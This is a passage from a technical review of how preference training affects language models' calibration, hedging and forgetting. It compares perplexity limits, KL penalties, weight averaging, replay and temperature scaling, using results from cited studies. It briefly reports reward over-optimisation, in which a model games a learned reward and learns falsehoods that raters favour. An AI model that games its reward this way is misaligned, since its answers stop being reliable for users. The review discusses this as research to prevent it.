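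The average gain makes the result look more impressive than it is. Sun and colleagues report that it rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama over ten tests. These are averages of relative changes, so they give great weight to SimpleQA, where scores are very low. The difference between scores of 0.5% and 3.0% on that test accounts for about 7.5 points of Qwen's increase. For Llama, SimpleQA contributes more than the entire increase. The scores for individual tests are better evidence, and on the whole they favour projection.

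In further tests with DPO on Qwen, the results depended heavily on the reference examples. Ordinary training lowered the model's SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. The score was 1.9% with only helpfulness examples, 3.2% with only truthfulness examples, and 3.4% with both. One or two hundred examples of each kind were enough. But when the researchers computed the gradients only once, the score fell to 1.5%, no better than with ordinary training. Recomputing them every five steps worked well. In supervised fine-tuning, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for training with general data.

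None of these tests measured calibration or hedging.

### What an average can hide

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens carry no facts. Suppose one token in 100 carries one, and preference training raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat. The average loss rises by 0.01 nats and perplexity by only 1%, which is well within an ε of 0.02, even though the model has forgotten a great deal. On the tokens that carry facts, the right token's probability has fallen by a factor of e, for instance from 90% to 33%.

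Sharpening can pass unnoticed in the same way. In the earlier worked example, training raised an answer's probability from 60% to 98.8%, and the loss on such questions rose from 0.67 to 1.77 nats. If one token in 100 of the reference text is an answer of this kind, the average loss rises by 0.011 nats, which is within an ε of 0.02. If the developer measures the loss on the answer tokens alone, the same ε stops the probability at about 69%. A perplexity constraint could therefore limit sharpening quite tightly, but only on text that consists of answers.

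Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a more extreme form of dilution in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They consider models that copy strings of 0s and 1s. If a model of the usual kind copies some very long string with complete confidence, it must copy other strings wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero. In their experiments with Gemma 3 4B, the two strings were a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the row got longer, the model's chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings drew closer together. Veličković and colleagues point to an alternative, LongPPL, which might avoid the problem because it averages over far fewer tokens. A developer can do something similar by marking names, numbers and dates in the reference text and setting a separate limit on their loss.

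Their other objection is that perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. On two-way questions, a model that is always 95% confident and is right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.640. One that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time has a loss of 0.611, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity. This is a defect when choosing the most accurate model, but it helps protect calibration because becoming overconfident on the reference text raises perplexity. A model could still lose ten points of accuracy and satisfy the constraint by becoming better calibrated, so accuracy needs a separate test.

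Comparisons between different models show a similar mismatch. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) found that models with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text were usually more factually accurate. But GPT-J-6B had a lower perplexity than the much larger OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) and chose the factual statement less often (53.5% against 57.7%).

### Raw text and chat

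A model can learn to act differently in a chat while predicting ordinary text as well as before. The tokens that mark a user's turn don't occur in web pages, so a change that depends on those tokens hardly affects the loss on web pages. Adding "There is no single answer" to every reply also doesn't make a model worse at predicting an encyclopedia, because the sentence is good English.

InstructGPT provides some evidence of this gap. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly the models divided their probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and another with "she". The score is entropy in bits, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. They tested the sentences alone and after an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased.

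| Test, 175-billion-parameter models | GPT-3 | RLHF, no mix | RLHF with mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, sentence alone | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender, after the instruction | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs, sentence alone | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs, after the instruction | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

On plain sentences, the mix brought entropy almost exactly back to GPT-3's level. After an instruction, it recovered about two-thirds of the lost entropy on one test and none on the other. These results don't measure calibration, because neither sentence is the right one. They suggest that pretraining text can undo sharpening on similar text but leave much of it in place after an instruction.

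Using the reference model's chat answers as the constrained text would deal with the difference in format, though dilution returns in another form. A model often commits itself to hedging in its first few words. Suppose the reference model opens with a hedge 10% of the time, and the trained model does so 50% of the time. The loss on the reference model's answers rises by

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats per answer

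If the answers are 20 tokens long and nothing else changes, that is 0.018 nats per token, so an ε of 0.02 allows hedging to become five times as common. A limit of 0.02 nats on the whole answer would hold the hedging rate to about 17%, but it would also block almost every other change in style that preference training is supposed to make. A separate limit on the opening words would be more practical, but it would still preserve the reference model's habits, so it would not help if the reference model already over-hedges.

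### Kaplan's criticism of loss as a measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to pace their progress. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so companies under a limit would have an incentive to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

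Models with similar pretraining loss or perplexity can differ in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open models with the same pretrained perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%).

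Unlike Pachocki's limit, which would stop a model from becoming too good at prediction, the constraint on preference training stops it from becoming too bad. Kaplan's argument applies only in part to this constraint. The loss in his debate is that of the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect the effects of later training. A developer who constrains preference training measures the loss of the model being trained, which can show damage. But if a model's usefulness depends heavily on skills from later stages, a limit on its raw-text loss doesn't protect those skills. This matters when a developer applies preference training to a model that has already learned to reason step by step or use tools.

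Perplexity can also rise harmlessly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, even though its perplexity on normal text would be very high. In preference training, a model may likewise get worse at predicting advertisements, insults or page footers, and use up all of ε on losses that nobody minds. Cleaning the reference text reduces this problem.

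### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether limiting held-out perplexity preserves calibration or reduces hedging, and no paper appears to have proposed an adaptive perplexity limit for that purpose. The closest precedent is the pretraining mix, which OpenAI introduced to protect scores on public datasets.

The closest experiments constrained KL divergence rather than perplexity. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), unconstrained reinforcement learning raised a model's score on maths problems by 0.20, but lowered its TruthfulQA score by 0.139 and raised its ECE by 0.108. A KL penalty helped maintain calibration but limited the gains in reasoning. *SuperHF* (2023) reported better calibration from supervised training with a KL constraint than from ordinary PPO. These results make it plausible that keeping a model near its starting point helps, but they don't show that limiting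 perplexity on raw text would have the same effect.

Theory gives little reason to expect that a perplexity constraint will keep a model's stated confidence calibrated. Lovén and colleagues point out that an added safety constraint restricts what a model does, but not how its reported confidence relates to its true chance of success. A limit on the loss over web text doesn't constrain this relation either, because web pages rarely contain a model's report of its own confidence.

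A developer could test this directly without much difficulty by training the same reference model four times: with no added constraint, with a limit on perplexity on raw text, with a limit on perplexity on the reference model's chat answers, and with a larger KL penalty. The developer should compare versions that reached the same reward, because any constraint looks protective if it keeps the model from learning. They would need to report accuracy on each question, the ECE and AUROC of token confidence, and the shares of right and wrong answers that contain a hedge.

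### Constraining accuracy instead

A developer who wants to keep accuracy can constrain it directly by requiring A ≥ A₀ − m, where A is the share of right answers on a set of questions, A₀ is the reference model's share and m is the margin. Sun and colleagues regard direct constraints on benchmark scores as usually impractical, because a score has no gradient and measuring it at every step takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning can work without that gradient by treating each right answer as a reward of 1. Accuracy is then an average reward that must stay at or above a minimum, which is the kind of constraint Dhillon and colleagues designed their method to handle. They demonstrated the method with answer length, among other properties.

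An accuracy floor still takes a lot of computation to enforce. At 80% accuracy, a batch of 256 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a multiplier that enforces a one-point margin would mostly react to noise unless it used an average over many batches. The model also has to generate an answer to every question, whereas measuring perplexity only requires it to score existing text. Like the rewards for accurate confidence, an accuracy floor also needs an answer key.

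The table compares three limits on two of the changes described above. In one, the model sharpens an answer, raising its probability from 60% to 98.8%. In the other, it partly forgets a fact, and the right answer's probability falls from 90% to 33%. Answers make up one token in 100 of the raw text, and every question in the set changes in the same way.

| Limit | Sharpening | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
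| Loss on raw text may rise by 0.02 nats | Rises by 0.011: allowed | Rises by 0.010: allowed |
| Loss on answer tokens may rise by 0.02 nats | Rises by 1.10: blocked | Rises by 1.00: blocked |
| Accuracy may fall by 1 point | Rises by 7.8 points: allowed | Falls by 57 points: blocked |

An accuracy floor detects forgetting that perplexity on raw text misses. It can't detect sharpening, because sharpening makes sampled answers correct more often. The loss on answer tokens detects both, and for short factual questions it takes less compute to measure than accuracy, so it is the better constraint during training. Accuracy is still the better final check, because the loss can improve while the number of correct answers falls. Neither limit discourages needless hedging, since neither measures the wording around the answer.

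## Limiting how far training moves the model

Developers can often limit how much training changes the model instead of using a perplexity limit, which needs suitable reference text, or an accuracy floor, which needs an answer key. A model that stays close to its starting point should keep most of what it knew, and experiments broadly support this for accuracy. However, most of the methods reduce reward somewhat, and researchers have rarely checked how they affect calibration.

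| Method | What stays fixed | What the developer tunes |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reference model, from which the penalty measures distance | The price of distance, β |
| Early stopping | The training method | The step at which training ends |
| Low-rank updates | The original weights | The rank of the added matrices |
| Weight averaging | The models before and after training | The share of the trained model, α |
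| Training on the model's own samples | The source of the training answers | How often the model writes new ones |
| Replay of earlier successes | A store of right answers from earlier in the run | The weight on repeating them |

Low-rank updates restrict the form of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, LoRA writes the change as the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many.

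### The cost in reward

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared most of these methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. After fine-tuning it on conversations, they trained it in rounds. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model chose the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

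The researchers then tried five ways to keep the skills: stopping training after two, four, six or eight of the ten rounds, penalising the distance between the old and new weights, using LoRA, penalising differences between the old and new models' output probabilities, and averaging the two models' weights. Every method saved some skill and lowered the reward. At a given reward, weight averaging kept more skill than nearly all the alternatives.

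They tested the KL penalty separately, using PPO with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty preserved some of the skill otherwise lost in training, but averaging preserved more at the same reward. Lowering the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, but below 0.05, training collapsed before the model reached its best reward.

Mixing in pretraining text, which worked for InstructGPT, did less well here. Even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data, it beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on translation and common sense. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample, about 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining data, was too small to cover everything the model could do.

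It is less clear why averaging did so well. The researchers' explanation is that a model's lower layers contain general features, such as representations of words, that both old and new tasks use, so combining two versions of these layers helps with both. In support of this, averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers raised both the reward and the other scores. Another, simpler reason may be that averaging moves the weights back whatever the prompt, whereas a KL penalty, which failed to recover InstructGPT's reading scores, acts only on answers to the training prompts.

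A version that chose a different α for each third of the layers also produced small gains on Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, with no loss on any measure. The model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

### Choosing an averaging weight

If θ₀ stands for the weights before preference training and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

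(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

A developer can try many values of α after a single training run but must train again for each new value of β. The figures below are invented, for a test of 3,700 questions on which 6% of answers flip between right and wrong, so the standard error of a change in accuracy is 0.40 points. The last column is the lower end of the 90% interval.

| α | Reward | Accuracy | Change in accuracy | Lower end |
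|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80.0% | | |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 80.1% | +0.1 | −0.56 |
| 0.4 | 1.72 | 79.7% | −0.3 | −0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 79.1% | −0.9 | −1.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.98 | 77.9% | −2.1 | −2.76 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 75.8% | −4.2 | −4.86 |

Suppose the developer has decided in advance to accept an accuracy loss of at most one point. At α = 0.6 the measured loss is within that margin, but the data are compatible with a loss of more than 1.5 points, so the model fails. The largest α that passes is 0.4, which keeps 72% of the gain in reward. Averaging is worthwhile here because most of the reward gain comes at low α, before most of the accuracy loss. If both had changed linearly with α, keeping 72% of the gain would have lowered accuracy by 3 points. The developer should confirm the choice on a second set of questions, because the first set was used to pick the best of several candidates.

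Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. This is surprising, because by their formula that setting keeps only a fifth of the change from training. The result would be easier to understand if 0.2 were the earlier model's share. Either way, it is safer to measure reward and alignment tax across the full range of α than to copy the number.

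Averaging should also undo some of the sharpening that preference training causes, though not all of it. Averaging the log probabilities of two models, which is simpler to analyse than averaging their weights, gives

π_ref^(1−α) · π*^α ∝ π_ref · exp(αr/β)

This is the optimum for a KL penalty with a coefficient of β/α instead of β. In the earlier example, training with β = 0.05 raised an answer's probability from 60% to 98.8%. With α = 0.4, the averaged model would give it 88%, which is still 28 points too high. By the same arithmetic, if training raised the share of hedged answers from 10% to 50%, averaging would lower it to 21%. Averaging the weights produces these figures only approximately, and the approximation gets worse the further apart the two models are.

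### A small divergence, or the model's own samples?

Two research groups have tried to explain why some kinds of training cause more forgetting than others, and they seem to disagree about the role of KL divergence.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question. Both methods taught the new task, but supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on older abilities such as general knowledge and programming, while GRPO left them almost unchanged.

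To find out what determined the forgetting, they used a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small image classifier to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

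They also worked out which labels would teach the digit task perfectly with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the divergence mattered more than the algorithm.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using answers from a larger model for the supervised training. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on the new task and on average across the other tasks. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic.

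| Model and new task | Supervised: new | Supervised: others | GRPO: new | GRPO: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-following | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
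| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. When the researchers removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. They concluded that the models forgot less because they trained on their own current answers. Supervised training could also limit forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Forgetting was still severe when the model wrote the answers only once, before training began.

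Both findings can be true, because a model can stay close to its starting point without a penalty, and adding one then changes little. Suppose a model gives one right answer, A, 30% of the time, another right answer, B, 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer removes the wrong ones and leaves A and B in their old ratio of three to one. The KL divergence from the starting model is then log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the minimum for a model that always answers correctly. Supervised training on demonstrations that all give B leads to a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model.

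So the experiment by Chen and colleagues rules out the penalty as the main cause, but not the small divergence. They have other evidence against the divergence. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. They also compared supervised training on the larger model's answers and on each small model's own original answers, using two small models and three tasks. In four of the six cases, the run with the larger divergence forgot less.

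KL divergences on different tasks may not be comparable. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14 points on other tasks after supervised training on MMLU with a divergence of 3.0, but less than one point after GRPO on Countdown with a divergence of 34.9. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL limit that worked on one task will work on another.

Both studies based rewards on checking answers rather than on human preferences, which limits what they imply for preference training. PPO trains on the model's own answers, yet InstructGPT lost up to 20 points on some tests when PPO was used without the pretraining mix. Lin and colleagues also trained on the model's own answers, in rounds of sampling, and the model still lost its skill at translation. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did, and a broad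 change in conversational style may be a target of that kind. Training on the model's own samples is still a sensible default because it gives some protection against forgetting. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons lacks that protection, so a developer who uses it has more reason to generate fresh pairs between passes.

### How much divergence is too much

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used preference training to make Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5 safe, then fine-tuned them on grade-school maths with settings from gentle to aggressive. Rewards for safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and preference-trained models grew, though larger models held up better. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness fell sharply in all the models. At that divergence, the fine-tuned model gives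 the tokens it writes about 1.35 times the probability they would have had before fine-tuning, on a geometric average.

That figure is a useful warning level for similar fine-tuning, but it is not a safe level, because the rewards were already falling before the models reached it. Dividing by the number of tokens makes short and long answers easier to compare.

The developer of the first model can't force later users to stay within a limit, so Sabbaghi and colleagues change the preference training instead. They maximise the worst average reward among all models within a given KL distance. In place of the average reward for a prompt, this leads to

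−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. After later training on code, a model trained on maths in this way was 22% more accurate on the MATH benchmark than one trained with GRPO.

The formula guards against bad outcomes, which may make a model hedge more. This follows from the algebra, but nobody seems to have tested it. Suppose a right direct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and a hedged one 0. Under the ordinary objective, answering a question directly scores better than hedging if more than 50% of the model's sampled answers to it are right. With λ = 1, the threshold rises to 73%. A developer who uses the formula should therefore track the share of right answers that come with a hedge.

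### Forgetting within a single run

A model can also forget what it learned earlier in the same training run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, using reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, maths and code, with a fixed set of questions and no KL penalty. For each test question, they recorded the model's best success rate so far. The attained gain is the rise from the starting rate to that best rate, and the unrecovered loss is the drop from the best rate to the current one. If a model's success rate on a question goes from 20% to 90% and then back to 60%, the attained gain is 70 points and the unrecovered loss is 30. The change in accuracy would show only the net gain of 40 points.

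This happens because the algorithm learns by comparing each sampled answer with the average for that question. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the question contributes nothing to the update. The model then drifts on questions it has mastered. If it drifts so far that it never produces a right answer, training has nothing to reinforce and the model can't recover.

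To test whether this changing mix of examples was enough to cause forgetting, the researchers collected the successful answers from their runs and used them for supervised training, either in the original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject, including from 12.4 points to 4.3 for Llama 3.2 3B on code. Both versions learned from the same answers, so the order must have caused the difference.

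A real training run can replay old answers, although it can't mix in answers from later in the run. The researchers stored correct answers and added a supervised loss on them with a weight of 0.1, favouring questions the model rarely got right. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training, then of training with replay. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct.

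| Model and task | Accuracy | Coverage | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 34.4%, 41.3% | 68.8%, 75.5% | 17.5, 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 63.0%, 65.2% | 70.3%, 83.7% | 7.9, 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 60.5%, 59.6% | 69.8%, 77.9% | 9.1, 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic puzzles | 31.8%, 58.6% | 31.8%, 59.4% | 0.2, 1.7 |

Replay reduced both the peak gains and the later losses. On maths, Qwen3-8B's attained gain fell from 28.2 points to 22.1, but the model kept far more of that gain, so its net gain rose from 10.7 to 17.6. On the arithmetic puzzles, by contrast, the model lost almost nothing under standard training because it had stopped learning early. Replay kept supplying enough correct answers for it to continue learning.

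A KL penalty worked less well than replay. It reduced forgetting but also limited learning, and on maths the model still forgot more than it did with replay. At high learning rates, replay reliably prevented training from collapsing, but the penalty didn't. Shen and colleagues point out that the penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, which lacked the skills it later learned. On code, the penalty preserved most of the coverage because the starting model could already solve nearly every problem in 64 tries.

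Replay can be applied to preference training only with care. A verifier ensures that the stored answers are correct. If a reward model selected them instead, the model would keep training on answers that scored well, including any falsehoods that raters like.

### When the KL penalty is too weak

Forgetting isn't the only reason to limit the change. In over-optimisation, the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, because the model has found answers unlike those the raters judged. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak to do so, and propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

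χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ ( Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) − 1 )

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. The table shows the penalty under each divergence when training raises the probability of one of two possible answers to 50%.

| Probability under the reference model | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
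| 0.1% | 2.76 | 125 |

KL penalises making the rare answer common about 5 times as much as making the more familiar one common, and χ² penalises it about 140 times as much. The χ² penalty is the right kind for limiting over-optimisation, because the preference data contain few examples of answers that the reference model hardly ever gives, so the reward model's scores for them are mostly guesswork.

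In DPO, the change takes one line of code. The new method replaces log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Suppose the reference model gives a false answer a probability of 0.1%, and the reward model scores it one point above the true one. With β = 0.1, the best model under the KL penalty gives the false answer 96% of the time, compared with 0.9% under the combined penalty.

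Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, their method does about as well as any model whose answers the preference data cover well. Earlier analyses of PPO and DPO in a simplified setting required the data to cover every model that training might consider. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a supervised loss to DPO, a popular remedy, doesn't give the same guarantee for realistic language models. Their guarantee concerns what raters prefer, so it doesn't protect against a falsehood that raters would choose.

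The method also does little for calibration. In the earlier example with answers at 60% and 40%, the leading answer still reaches 95% under the combined penalty, compared with 98.8% under the KL penalty alone. Neither answer was rare at the start, so the ratio never gets large enough for the chi-squared term to have much effect. The researchers tested the method against DPO on summarisation, which has no single right answer to check a model's confidence against.

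### Evidence on calibration

The comparisons by Lin, Shenfeld, Chen, Shen and their colleagues all judge forgetting by accuracy or similar task scores, which can hold steady while calibration gets worse, as they did for GPT-4. The puzzle results in the replay experiment hint at this problem. Under standard training, accuracy and coverage were both 31.8%, which can happen only if the model solved each puzzle in practically every sample or in none. With replay they were 58.6% and 59.4%, so the model solved almost twice as many puzzles but still solved each one in nearly every sample or in none.

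*SuperHF* (2023) is one of the few studies that also measured calibration. Its method resembles Lin and colleagues' rounds of sampling. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model is then fine-tuned on that answer with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, a LLaMA-7B model reached the highest reward but gave very similar answers to different prompts. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, its answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's, and its reward was slightly lower.

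The researchers measured calibration on MMLU as the mean squared difference between confidence and accuracy across ten bins. The last column shows the square root, which gives a typical gap between the two.

| Model | Squared error | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 15 points |
| LLaMA-7B after PPO | 0.0162 | 13 points |
| LLaMA-7B after SuperHF | 0.0158 | 13 points |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B | 0.0081 | 9 points |
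| Instruction-tuned, after PPO | 0.0102 | 10 points |
| Instruction-tuned, after SuperHF | 0.0050 | 7 points |

When training started from the instruction-tuned model, PPO made calibration slightly worse, while SuperHF improved it and also earned more reward. Average scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and safety hardly changed. This shows that a model can gain reward without losing accuracy or calibration, although SuperHF took about six times as long to train.

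The SuperHF study doesn't show that the KL penalty caused the difference in calibration. Ordinary PPO has a KL penalty too, and the study didn't measure calibration with and without one. The researchers suspect that the supervised loss helped, but that loss trains a model to match the answers that the reward model picked, not how often those answers are right. The two methods also compute the penalty in opposite directions. SuperHF uses KL(π_ref‖π), which heavily penalizes abandoning any answer that the original model gave often. PPO's version penalizes the model less for dropping alternatives, as it does when its distribution sharpens. This could explain part of the difference, but testing it would require runs that differ only in the direction of the penalty.

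*CARE-RFT* comes closest to testing the penalty directly. In that paper, a KL penalty helped maintain calibration but reduced the gains in reasoning. A developer could test weight averaging without any further training, because the models before and after preference training already exist. The developer would only need to average them at several values of α and measure the ECE and AUROC of token confidence and the two hedging rates at each value.

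## Restoring calibration after training

Many developers start from a finished model and can't rerun its preference training, so how they can restore calibration depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send prompts can ask the model how confident it is. Temperature scaling also requires answer probabilities and questions with known answers, though a pretrained model can replace the known answers. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights.

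### Asking for a confidence score

Asking a model to state its confidence once looked like the easiest way to restore calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that chat models of the time gave for their answers being right with probabilities estimated from repeated samples. The stated probabilities often had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the sampled ones. Asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, reduced the error further. The results were weaker for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

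The advantage of stated confidence has not held up well in newer models. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from families such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 38.3%, against 31.9% for token confidence. On maths questions, tested with seven models, the average was 52.2% for stated confidence and 26.4% for token confidence. Averaging the stated confidence from five replies lowered its ECE to 29.7% on the medical questions, but only to 41.3% on the maths questions.

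Results on MMLU are mixed. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, stated confidence was worse than token confidence for three of four models, though the gap was under two points for two of those three. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), stated confidence was better for two of three models.

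These comparisons differ from the 2023 one in that they use the probabilities the model assigns to option letters instead of sampling answers. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* also found that only some prompts produced well-calibrated scores. A developer therefore needs labelled questions to find out which prompt works, even though asking for a score requires none.

### Temperature scaling

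A model computes a score, or logit, for each option and then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the conversion:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, so the log odds are log 19, or 2.94. At T = 2 the log odds halve to 1.47, and the probabilities become about 0.81 and 0.19. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the labelled questions.

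In the earlier example where learned rewards raised a probability from 60% to 98.9%, setting the temperature T to 11 would reverse the change exactly. Real rewards are less regular, so no single temperature can undo all their effects.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves them in the same order, so accuracy can't change if the model always gives its most probable answer. But if the model in the example sampled from the scaled probabilities, it would give the less likely option 19% of the time instead of 5%. It is safer to use T only for computing the confidence and to generate answers as before.

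When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how they rank by confidence. For example, if the top option has 70% on one question, with three rivals at 10% each, and 60% on another, with one rival at 40%, then at T = 2 these confidences become 47% and 55%. AUROC can move a little in either direction as a result, but temperature scaling adds no information about which answers are wrong.

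One temperature may not suit every subject. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its leading answer on two-option questions in both law and history, but is right 81% of the time in law and 60% in history. Calibration requires a temperature of about 2 for law and 7.3 for history. A single temperature chosen on an equal mix would be about 3.4, which lowers every confidence to 70.5%, 10.5 points too low for law and 10.5 points too high for history. The ECE on the mix would still be zero because both subjects fall into the same bin.

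Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how badly a temperature can transfer between datasets. For each of four preference-trained models, they chose one T on exam questions and another on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, then tested both on exam questions. The table shows the ECE.

| Model | No correction | T from exam questions | T from Alpaca |
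|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 17.8% | 2.2% (T = 2.18) | 25.1% (T = 0.53) |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8% | 2.9% (T = 1.42) | 9.5% (T = 0.85) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2% | 5.9% (T = 1.98) | 6.1% (T = 1.48) |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 5.6% (T = 6.44) | 27.4% (T = 2.00) |

For Llama and Vicuna, the Alpaca temperature was below 1, so it made overconfident models more confident. This was a hard test, since instructions have little in common with exam questions. Xiao and colleagues also ran a milder test on versions of the same four models, fitting the temperature on a mix of three exam datasets and testing it on school science questions. Temperature scaling lowered ECE in all four models, from a range of 8.5–13.3% to a range of 2.2–11.6%.

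### Using the pretrained model instead of labels

Pretrained models are often well calibrated, so a developer can choose the temperature that brings a post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of its pretrained version. This requires only unlabelled questions. The method is harder to apply when the two models choose different answers.

Suppose that on a question with two options, A and B, the post-trained model gives A 95% and the pretrained model gives it 40%. No temperature can bring A below 50%, so the closest match to the pretrained model is an infinite temperature, which makes the options equal. Enough questions like this would make the post-trained model underconfident on every question. The comparison is also misleading, because the pretrained model's confidence in B reflects how often B is right, and post-training may have been correct to switch to A.

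*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* proposes DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), which drops these questions. It chooses T by minimising the KL divergence between the two models on the questions where they agree, then applies that T to every question.

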